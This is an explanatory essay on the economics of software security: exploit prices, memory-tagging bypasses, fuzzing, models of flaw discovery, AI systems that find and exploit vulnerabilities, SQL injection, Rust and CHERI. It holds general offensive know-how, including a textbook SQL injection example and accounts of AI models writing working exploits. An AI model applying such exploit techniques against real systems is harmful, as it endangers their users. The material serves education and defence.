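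Within a year researchers had got past MIE. In May 2026 Calif, a security company, announced an exploit for the kernel of a Mac with MIE and said that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof". Researchers also built an iPhone jailbreak that bypassed MIE, but Apple then blocked the jailbreak with an update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. In November Calif posted a video of an exploit that it said ran on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest setting for people at high risk. Calif had published no technical details by 8 November, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026).

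### Did attacks become dearer?

The prices that brokers advertise for exploits have risen sharply. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, estimates that an iPhone exploit cost $100,000 to $250,000 in 2012. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the broker Zerodium raised its offer from $500,000 to $1.5 million in 2016. In January 2019 Zerodium offered $2 million for an attack that needs no action from the phone's owner. According to 9to5Mac, its rival Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024, at least 20 times the 2012 estimate.

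By the compilation's estimate, though, brokers have usually paid 30 to 70% of their advertised maximum. It also lists Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, who stole eight exploits and sold them for $1.3 million in all to a Russian broker that had publicly offered up to $20 million. Stolen goods sell for less, so his case may exaggerate the gap between advertised and actual prices.

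Prices also follow supply and demand. In September 2019 Zerodium offered $2.5 million for an Android exploit, the first time it had offered more for Android than for iPhone. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security was improving. But iPhone exploits were plentiful at the time. One buyer quoted in Vice's *Exploit sellers say there are more iPhone hacks on the market* had started to refuse some, and Zerodium cut one of its iPhone offers. Middlemen also raise prices. In *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a former White House cyber official says that a researcher might sell a flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it.

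Estimates of the work involved are better evidence for the effect of mitigations. DeSombre Bernsen, who interviewed people in the trade, reports that a zero-day exploit for a widely used product may take 6 to 18 months of full-time work. Sellers once linked several exploits into a chain to get a higher price, but by 2025 an attack on a modern system often needed a chain to work at all. Each extra exploit takes time to test, and the product's maker may fix one of the flaws in the meantime.

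Google counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. Mitigations can lower this total by stopping attacks, but they can also raise it by making attackers use more flaws in each attack. Some phone exploits found in 2025 used three or more, each of which is counted separately. Investigators also found more complete exploit chains than before. Better detection raises the count too. *The Proliferation of Zero-days*, on Schneier on Security, quotes experts who attributed an earlier sudden doubling to improved detection.

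Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defences work, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Products for businesses accounted for 43 of the 90 flaws, a record, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment. Many of these flaws let an attacker insert commands into a request without corrupting any memory, so none of the mitigations above except sandboxing would make much difference. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compared price lists and found that brokers pay much less for flaws in equipment at the edge of a company's network than for other exploits. Attacks on phones and browsers almost certainly became more expensive, and some attackers responded by moving to cheaper targets.

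High development costs also protect people only from attackers who have to pay them, because copying an existing exploit costs almost nothing. By November 2026, criminals were targeting ordinary people with iPhone spyware once reserved for governments, according to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026).

### When labour gets cheap

Mozilla has written that software makers had long quietly accepted that bringing exploits to zero was "an unrealistic goal". They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Even those attackers would hesitate to use an exploit casually, because the victim might discover it and the maker would fix the flaw. Mozilla thought attackers still had the advantage, because they needed only one gap and defenders had too much code to cover with the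 tools they had.

Raising the cost of an attack was a sensible aim, and it worked for most people. But it ties the strength of a defence to the price of skilled labour. Suppose a mitigation adds six months to the time needed to write an exploit, and a specialist costs $300,000 a year. The mitigation then adds $150,000 to the cost of an attack. If a new tool does the same work in a hundredth of the time, the delay shrinks to about two days and the added cost to $1,500 plus the price of the tool, even though the program and its defences have not changed. Attackers also lose their reluctance to waste an exploit, because they can soon make another.

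In 2026 AI models wrote or helped people write working exploits for fully defended browsers and operating systems in hours or days. One of these was the Mac exploit that bypassed MIE.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that make an attack tedious but not impossible to lose much of their value against attackers with such tools. They think hard barriers will hold up better, and give non-executable memory and address randomisation as examples. Non-executable memory fits the description, because data in a protected region cannot run. Randomisation fits it less well, because a good enough searcher can get round it. Carlini and colleagues themselves describe exploits that used one flaw to find out where the Linux kernel was in memory and a second to take it over.

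Layered defences can still be a serious obstacle. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Anthropic's model found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's defences kept it from turning any of them into a working remote exploit. Its only working exploits were for attackers who could already run programs on the machine. This was one model tested on one kernel in early 2026, and a more capable searcher might do better.

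Defences also differ in what they require of an attacker. Preparing an exploit takes labour, which an attacker can do in private and which better tools can reduce. Guessing a memory tag takes attempts on the victim's own device, where 15 out of 16 end in a crash. Better tools do not improve those odds, but they make it easier to find a leak that reveals the tag or a flaw that tagging does not cover.

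## 1990 to 2025: automated testing and whether flaws run out

Besides adding mitigations, software makers can search finished programs for flaws and remove them. Since 1990, machines have done a growing share of the searching. Engineers have disagreed for decades about how much finding and removing flaws improves security. Removing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, and a large program may have so many flaws that defenders and attackers rarely find the same one.

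### How a fuzzer works

In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and many standard Unix programs crashed when they received them. He then had his students feed random characters to these programs. In 1990 his group reported that random input crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the programs they tested on each version of Unix. Miller called the method fuzzing.

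Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. If a picture viewer rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes, a random file passes that check about once in 4.3 billion tries (256^4), so the fuzzer almost never tests the code behind it. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. American Fuzzy Lop, which the Google engineer Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made this approach popular.

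1. The compiler adds a small marker at every branch, a point where the program chooses what to do next.
2. The tester supplies a few ordinary inputs, such as small valid pictures.
3. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for example by flipping bits, deleting a stretch or joining two inputs together.
4. It runs the program on the result and records which branches the program took.
5. If the program crashes or freezes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.
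6. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
7. It returns to step 3, often thousands of times a second.

If the picture viewer checks its four bytes one at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. If each try changes one randomly chosen byte of the four to a random value, the chance of getting the next byte right is 1 in 1,024, so the fuzzer needs about 4,000 tries to get all four instead of billions. But if the viewer compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct input opens no new branch, and the fuzzer needs another way to find the right bytes.

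The fuzzer also has to detect when something has gone wrong. A program that reads slightly past the end of a buffer often keeps running with no visible error, so testers build a special version that checks memory accesses and stops at the first bad one it detects. That version is too slow for most everyday use but fast enough for testing. Flaws that do not involve memory are harder to catch. Google's Markup saved its cropped pictures without crashing, so a fuzzer would have found nothing wrong unless someone had programmed it to check for leftover data.

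Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked on mathematical proofs about software for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing because it "just works". It found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code, and the developers fixed them. He stresses that fuzzing gives no guarantee, and that the number of bugs it finds depends partly on how much fuzzing others have already done. When fuzzing finds no bugs, that result is therefore as hard to interpret as a tiger team's failure to break in.

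In 2014 two teams independently discovered Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read the private memory of servers using OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In response, Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs and privately reports the results to their developers. By May 2025 it had helped them find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

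OSS-Fuzz covers those projects very unevenly. To test a library, somebody has to write a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the library through a fixed set of calls. The fuzzer never reaches code that those calls don't lead to. Google estimated in 2023 that OSS-Fuzz reached about 30% of the average project's code. Chauvin writes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that coverage is very low for many programs that critical infrastructure depends on, and that fuzzers can barely test network protocols at all. He adds that attackers deliberately look where nobody is fuzzing. Even the covered code may still contain flaws, because a line can work correctly on a million inputs and fail on another.

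### One tester against ten thousand

A defender who searches much harder than the attacker might still miss the flaw the attacker finds. The best-known illustration is in Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson was a security engineer at Cambridge University, not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report.

Ross Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

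With a million bugs to find, a tester hits one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000. But Brian has put in only a hundredth of the billion hours it takes on average to find any particular bug, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is about 1%. (The paper mistakenly gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the correct figures strengthen its point.) Brian would need almost 70 years to have an even chance of finding Paddy's bug, and Paddy would find dozens more in the meantime.

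Anderson considered three ways defenders might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers or have to trade flaws with other groups, but that would still take far less effort than Brian's work. Second, a single change might remove many flaws at once, for example a new compiler that stops every stack overflow. Third, the part that matters for security could be small enough for Brian to find every bug in it, as the builders of security kernels had hoped. Anderson thought the third unlikely to happen soon, because it would make work harder for the developers whom companies like Microsoft needed to attract.

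Like the earlier model of searching, the example treats all bugs as equally hard to find. If some are much easier to find than others, Brian and Paddy will both tend to find those first, and Brian will already have fixed many of the bugs Paddy finds.

### Easier searching for both sides

Programmers were also arguing over whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. Soon afterwards, Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that in the ideal case it helps both equally. This time his model allowed some bugs to be harder to find than others. Testers find the easy ones first, and under certain assumptions the chance that the next test causes a failure falls to about *K*/*t* after *t* hours of testing and fixing, where *K* depends on the code's initial quality.

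Suppose that hiding the source makes every bug seven times harder to find. The defenders' *t* hours of testing then find only as many bugs as *t*/7 hours would with the source, so more bugs remain, and each test with the source would be seven times as likely to find one. But the attacker also works at a seventh of the speed, so the two factors cancel and the attacker's chance of success in the next hour is still *K*/*t*. The same reasoning applies if publishing the source, or a better tool, makes searching easier for everyone.

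The sevens cancel only if the defenders did all their testing under the same conditions as the attacker. Anderson pointed out that if a maker suddenly gives its outside testers the source code, the product at first looks less reliable, because they find bugs faster. Its apparent reliability soon returns to the old level, but by then the maker has had to fix many more bugs. The same would happen if a powerful new search tool appeared after the software was in use, and, as in the earlier model, attackers would benefit before defenders.

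Anderson listed other things that upset the balance. Some makers keep quiet about flaws or fix them slowly. Anderson's team gave one maker nine months' notice, and it spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Attackers can also concentrate on one neglected part of a program, while volunteers mostly fix what annoys them.

Hiding the source code may also change who searches for flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, built a game-theoretic model in which hackers choose which system to examine. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones do, so they are more willing to pay the extra cost of examining a closed system. Park and Park proved that, with enough hackers, malicious hackers are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning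 hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

### Do the flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), security consultant Eric Rescorla questioned whether researchers should look for flaws at all. Once researchers publish a flaw and its fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, and attackers use it to break into machines that lack the fix. If no attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, publishing it caused those break-ins without preventing any.

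Rescorla called the harm from attacks after publication *C*_pub and the harm from secret attacks before it *C*_priv. A researcher who publishes causes *C*_pub for certain. A researcher who says nothing risks both harms, but only if a malicious person finds the flaw independently, which happens with probability *p*. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub.

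If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, for instance, *p* must be above 80%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked at whether the supply of flaws was shrinking. A researcher and an attacker will probably find the same flaws if a program has few left, but almost never if the supply is practically endless. He used 1,391 flaws in widely used programs from a US government database to check whether discoveries declined as software aged. He found no significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

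Even when Rescorla analysed the data in a way that exaggerated the decline in discoveries, it took about three years to find half the flaws (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5). At that speed, leaving a flaw alone postpones the harm by several years on average. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if secret attacks would add at least 12% to the total harm, and Rescorla doubted that they usually would. He suggested moving some effort from routine searching to faster patching and recovery, but made an exception for research into new classes of flaw and automatic ways of finding them.

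Rescorla acknowledged that his database was poor and that he could not measure how hard people were searching. Failing to find a significant decline in poor data is weak evidence that there was no decline. He also wrote that automatic patching would make publishing flaws more attractive, and phones and browsers now commonly update themselves.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter collected better data for *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared unusually strongly about security, so if its flaws were not running out, those of other systems presumably weren't either. They followed the system through fifteen releases over seven and a half years, starting with the release of May 1998. For each of 140 flaws reported in that time, they searched the old source code by hand to find when it had first appeared.

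Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the 1998 release. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, with one apparently outside the count. By the end of the sixth year, the decline in reports of old flaws was statistically significant. Ozment and Schechter tested seven standard models of how software becomes more reliable, and only one fitted the data acceptably. According to that model, people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws, and the rate of new reports had dropped from one every 20 days to one every 42.

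The decline was slow. People took more than two and a half years to report the first half of the old flaws that came to light. At the end of the study, 61% of the code was still unchanged from 1998, so the old flaws still mattered a great deal. Later releases had also introduced 53 new flaws. The study could not measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, so some of the decline may have come from people losing interest in old code.

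In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, though today's programmers do not necessarily write more secure code. Firefox had nearly ten times as many known flaws per line as OpenBSD. Together these studies are fairly good evidence that patient searching uses up the flaws in code that stays the same. They are weaker evidence for a whole product, because its makers keep adding code.

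### How often two people find the same flaw

Another way to settle the argument is to count how often people independently find the same flaw. American officials needed this number too, because when their agencies find a flaw, they have to decide whether to report it to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Two studies published in 2017 had different results.

RAND, a research institute, obtained records of 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* reports that others independently found and published 5.7% of the group's flaws in a typical year, and that the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead measures how often two people reported the same flaw to a program's maker. It found duplicate reports for 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of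 them serious.

| Whose flaws | How often somebody else found them |
|---|---|
| Private group (RAND) | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
| OpenSSL | 2 of 57 |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android | 21.9% |

Herr and colleagues had to lower their figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points after first publication. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records turned out to come from Google's own fuzzing system reporting the same flaw twice.

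Part of the difference comes from who was searching. Chrome and Android attract many researchers who examine the same product, often with the same tools, in the hope of a reward. The group that RAND studied wanted flaws it could exploit and keep using, and its records covered 64 vendors. It probably avoided looking where others were, or had the skill to search more deeply.

The studies also counted over different periods. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the flaw became public, because people have little reason to report a known flaw. Their figures would presumably be higher if every flaw had stayed secret for a year. More than 60% of the repeat finds for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which suggests that some flaws are easier to spot, or that a new tool or technique had led several people to the same flaw.

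Neither study measured how often a hostile group finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret, which is what critics of government secrecy most want to know. Ablon compared privately found flaws with public ones, and Herr and colleagues compared public reports with each other. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warned that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual.

Still, the two rates give a rough idea of how little ordinary searching hindered a skilled attacker. If an attacker held 50 secret flaws, defenders would independently find about three of them a year at RAND's rate and about six at Herr and colleagues' rate, so an attacker who replaced them that quickly would not run out.

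### Why the next flaw costs more

For *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same flaws in half the time. But to keep finding more flaws in the same time, they had to keep multiplying the number of machines.

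For example, suppose each flaw in a program is triggered by half as many random inputs as the one before, and one machine finds the first ten flaws in a day. Two machines try inputs twice as fast, so they find those ten in half a day, but running for the whole day finds only one more. With 1,024 machines, the first ten take less than a minute and a half, but a full day of searching finds only twenty in total.

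Real flaws are not spaced so neatly, but Anderson's formula gives a similar pattern. If the chance of a failure falls as *K*/*t*, the total number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of *t*, so finding each further flaw multiplies the testing required.

This helps a defender who fuzzes first. If Google has run 1,000 machines for a day and fixed the flaws they found, an attacker running the same fuzzer on ten machines will almost certainly find nothing that day. To find even a few flaws that Google missed, the attacker would need several times as many machines as Google. Paddy's advantage over Brian disappears in this case because both find the easy flaws first.

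If nobody has fuzzed the program, the same arithmetic helps the attacker. One machine finds the ten easiest flaws in a day, and an attacker needs only one or two good ones. The result also applies only to a given fuzzer. Someone who writes a harness for neglected code, or invents a fuzzer that gets past checks that stopped the old one, can again find flaws easily. The defender can never find every flaw by adding machines, because the rarest ones always take more machine time than the budget allows.

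### The first AI systems

Google first used large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, to write fuzz harnesses. In November 2024 it reported that these harnesses had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, which OSS-Fuzz had been testing for years. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google thought that no existing human-written harness could have reached it. The fuzzer hadn't changed, but it was now testing code where nobody had yet found the easy flaws.

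Big Sleep, a project of Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a language model to search for flaws much as a human researcher would. The model reads source code, guesses what might go wrong, writes a test and checks the result in a debugger. In the autumn of 2024 the team gave it recent changes to SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and had it look for similar problems that the developers had missed. It found a memory flaw that an attacker could probably have exploited. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google called this the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

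The researchers then fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time and did not find the flaw. That is only about six days on one processor core, so a longer run might have found it. But SQLite is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, and its usual tests had missed the flaw too. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers knew about and were preparing to use. Google's analysts had already seen signs of the planned attack, which helped them direct the search. The following month Google listed Big Sleep's first 20 finds in open-source software. The system had found and reproduced each one by itself, and a person checked each report before Google sent it.

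DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year public competition that ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams. Each team entered a system that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system generally had to produce an input that triggered it. A patch had to stop that input from triggering the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions.

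Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or more than three-quarters, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43 of the planted flaws. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task, not counting the two years the teams spent building their systems.

The contest was easier than ordinary security work in one respect, because the organisers supplied fuzz harnesses and the systems did not have to work out where an attacker might get in. The seven systems found the 54 flaws between them, and no single system found them all. The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. Its system combined language models with conventional fuzzers and other program-analysis tools.

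The most important result may have been the patches. For years, OSS-Fuzz had sent some developers more reports than they could handle, and a system that also writes and tests a repair saves them part of the work. DARPA asked the finalists to publish their systems as free software, and four of the seven had done so by the time it announced the results. Both defenders and attackers could start using those systems immediately.

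## 1995 to 2026: removing a whole class of flaw

Fuzzers find flaws one at a time, while programmers keep adding new ones. A more ambitious approach is to change the programmers' tools so that they can't make a certain kind of mistake, or so that the program stops before the mistake does harm. Engineers call this eliminating a vulnerability class. If the tools work as intended, the program is safe from that class of flaw.

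Java, released by Sun Microsystems in 1995, brought memory safety to millions of programmers. A Java program checks every access to a list against the list's length. It also reclaims memory only when no part of the program can still reach it, so no pointer refers to reclaimed memory. This reclaiming takes extra time and memory, and the makers of operating systems and browsers mostly stayed with C and C++. Meanwhile, web programmers were learning to eliminate a class of flaw unrelated to memory.

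### Keeping data out of commands

Most websites keep their records in a database, which they question in a language called SQL. Suppose a staff directory looks up phone numbers by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command:

```
"SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '" + typed + "'"
```

This works for Smith. In O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, so the database reads the rest as part of the command and reports an error. The error shows that the database can treat part of a name as a command, so an attacker could type a "name" containing a command to retrieve other people's records. This is SQL injection, which hackers described publicly in 1998.

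Programmers can try to neutralise apostrophes before pasting, but they have to remember to do it every time. A parameterised query makes that unnecessary:

```
query("SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?", typed)
```

The database receives the command with a question mark in it and interprets the command. It then puts the typed text in the question mark's place, as a value to compare with the names in the table. Nothing the visitor types can change the command, because the database has already interpreted it. If someone types an entire SQL command, the database looks for an employee with that name and finds none.

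The protection has gaps. The question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so programmers who let visitors choose how to sort a list often go back to pasting input into the query. Programmers also don't have to use parameters. In 2023, 25 years after the first public description of SQL injection, a criminal group used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

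A database library can close both gaps by accepting only command text that the programmer wrote in the source code. A program that pastes a visitor's words into a command won't compile. Google (2024) calls this approach Safe Coding and reports that it has also worked well against cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a stranger's text as a program.

### One owner at a time

Rust, a language sponsored by Mozilla that had its first stable release in 2015, provides memory safety without Java's automatic reclaiming of unused memory. The compiler enforces three main rules before the program runs. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program may borrow the value, but at any moment it can have either several readers or a single writer. No borrower may outlast the owner.

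The Rust compiler rejects this program:

```rust
let message = String::from("Meet at noon");
let note = &message;      // note borrows the message
drop(message);            // the owner gives the memory back
println!("{note}");       // note tries to read it
```

The Rust compiler reports an error at the third line because the program cannot give up `message` while it is still borrowed. A C compiler will generally accept the equivalent program, whose last line would use a pointer that is no longer valid.

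The rule about readers and writers prevents a less obvious mistake. Suppose one part of a program is reading the first item in a list while another part adds an item. If the list has outgrown its space, the program moves it somewhere larger, and the first part ends up reading memory that the list no longer occupies. Rust rejects the program because it adds an item, which requires a writer, while a reader is still active.

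Some mistakes depend on information the compiler can't have, such as a list position that a user types in. Rust checks the position while the program runs and stops the program if the position is out of range. An attacker may still be able to use this to crash the program, but not to read or change its memory.

No compiler can classify every program correctly, so Rust's compiler also rejects some harmless programs. Programmers have to rewrite those or switch off some of the checks.

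### Android's record

Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages in about 2019. That year, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Their share fell to 24% by 2024 and to less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google had projected 36 for 2024. The number fell every year except 2023, when it rose slightly.

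The memory-safety share alone could mislead, because it also falls when other flaws increase. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. The whole improvement therefore came from memory safety, while other kinds of flaw either became somewhat more common or attracted more attention.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years.

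One flaw is a tiny sample. But even if Google was lucky and should have expected five or six, the density would be about 1 per million lines, still roughly a thousandth of that in C and C++. A fairer objection is that people have searched the C and C++ code for much longer. Allowing for that could shrink the gap considerably, but would close it only if searchers had missed 99.9% of the flaws in the Rust code.

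Rust also turned out to be quicker to work with. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and that Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The Rust and C++ teams overlap, but engineers choose which projects to write in Rust, so the language may not explain the whole difference. Digital abandoned its secure kernel partly because the security work had delayed features that customers wanted, whereas Google's use of Rust seems to have sped development up.

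The 2026 figures are harder to interpret because the October and November totals don't separate memory flaws from others. Google fixed 25 Android flaws in October (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Memory flaws certainly remain, since December's 85 fixes included one for a video decoder that could write outside its memory and let an attacker run code (RodHat, *Android 17 QPR2*, 2026).

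### Does code grow safer with age?

Google achieved this without rewriting Android's old C and C++, which still made up most of the code in 2024. Its explanation is that flaws have a half-life. People keep finding and fixing them, so code that programmers leave alone contains fewer every year. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the fraction remaining after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ).

If λ is 2.5 years, the figure Google uses for its own projects, five-year-old code has 14% of its original flaws, or 7.4 times fewer than new code. The longer flaw lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source software correspond to a λ of about 4.1 years, which gives 3.4 times fewer. Preventing flaws in new code therefore matters most. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to a memory-safe language. In the simulation, the number of memory flaws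 fell sharply even while unsafe code was still growing. Google concluded that developers don't need to throw away or rewrite all their old code.

In 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had examined the browser. An older model had led to 22 security fixes two releases earlier. Mythos also found a memory flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had gone undetected for 16 years despite more than five million automated tests, according to Curtail's *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs*.

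The formula predicts that a few very old flaws will remain. After 16 years, about 1 flaw in 600 survives if λ is 2.5, and about 1 in 50 if it is 4.1. Code that started with 1,000 memory flaws per million lines would still have between 2 and 20. To refute Google's claim, the models would have to find about as many flaws per line in old code as in new code, and Mozilla's total of 271 doesn't separate old code from new.

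The more serious problem is that researchers estimate λ from the lifetimes of flaws that somebody found, which leaves out any flaw that no existing tool or person could find. The curve therefore describes how quickly the people and tools of the 2010s found the flaws they were able to find. A better searcher can find flaws whose numbers have not been falling at all, as happened when AI-written harnesses let fuzzers reach untested parts of OpenSSL.

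Old code is also plentiful. With λ at 4.1, ten million lines of ten-year-old code contain nearly as many flaws as one million new lines. Google's advice to fix new code first still looks right, because old flaws can't run out while programmers keep adding new ones. Its advice that old code can mostly wait was safer when attackers had no better tools than the people who had already searched that code.

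### Where the guarantee leaks

Rust's rules forbid some things that system software has to do, such as writing to a fixed memory address to control a device. Programmers can do these inside a block marked `unsafe`, which allows a few extra operations but leaves most of the usual checks on. The most important of these operations is using a raw pointer, an address that the compiler does not check. As in C, the programmer has to make sure it is valid.

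The trusted computing base of a Rust program includes every unsafe block in it. *RustGo* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that 131 of the 581 vulnerabilities recorded in a public Rust database from 2016 to 2023 were memory bugs, all caused by incorrect unsafe code. The damage can also appear outside the unsafe block. If unsafe code frees memory that ordinary code is still borrowing, the ordinary code will read the freed memory without breaking any rule itself. Yu and colleagues built a fuzzer that concentrates on the places where such errors can surface, and it found 13 new memory bugs in Rust projects.

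About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C, they would contain about 200, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep thinks the likely reasons are that most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks, that reviewers look harder at code marked unsafe, and that programmers wrap it in small modules they can check separately. Auditors can also concentrate on the marked code, whereas a memory flaw in C could be anywhere in the program.

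The one flaw that Google found was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. As a mitigation, Android's memory allocator puts forbidden zones next to large blocks of memory. The overflow ran into one of these zones and crashed the program, so attackers could not have exploited it.

The compiler and the standard library are part of the trusted computing base too. In 2018 Rust's developers fixed a standard library function for repeating text, which could overflow its buffer if the result was too long. A compiler fault reported in 2015 lets code with no unsafe block break memory safety. Someone published a collection of programs that exploit it in 2024, partly as a joke. Nobody would write such contorted code by accident, so the fault hardly matters when attackers can only send input, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who ran strangers' Rust code and relied on the compiler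 to contain it.

The guarantee also stops wherever Rust calls a library written in C, and most large systems mix the two. Linux 7.3 has about 56,000 lines of the kernel's own Rust out of 31 million lines in total, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). In December 2025 the kernel's maintainers published the first official vulnerability record for that Rust code, about a race condition in an unsafe block that could corrupt memory and crash the machine.

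### Bounds checks in the processor

CHERI, a design that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI began in 2010, moves the checks into hardware so that existing C and C++ code can benefit. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number, and a program can turn any number into a pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also record where the block of memory begins and ends and what the program may do with it.

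1. When a program asks for 512 bytes, the allocator returns a capability that covers exactly those 512 bytes.
2. The processor checks the limits at every read and write, and stops the program if it tries to go beyond them.
3. A program can narrow a capability, for example to pass on only part of a buffer, but it can never widen one.
4. Each capability has a hidden extra bit that marks it as genuine. If a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit, and the capability stops working.

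Under CHERI, an attacker who changes a stored address is left with a number that can't be used as an address. Memory tagging relies on the attacker not knowing a four-bit tag, but CHERI's limits on pointers don't need to be secret, so leaking them doesn't help the attacker.

CHERI handles pointers to freed memory less neatly. A capability to freed memory still looks valid, so the system has to find and cancel old capabilities before it reuses the space. CHERI also misses overflows from one field of a record into the next unless the compiler sets tighter limits. Stopping a program can itself be a problem, for example if the program was running a pump.

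Adapting software to CHERI takes little work. Cambridge researchers who moved about six million lines of C and C++ desktop software to it changed about 1 line in 4,000. The larger obstacles are memory use, because capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, and the need for new chips. Arm produced an experimental processor, Morello, and distributed boards to researchers in 2022. Several companies have since worked on small CHERI chips for embedded devices, but mainstream phones, laptops and servers still lack CHERI. Chip makers have little reason to add it until customers ask, which is hard for customers to do before their software supports it.

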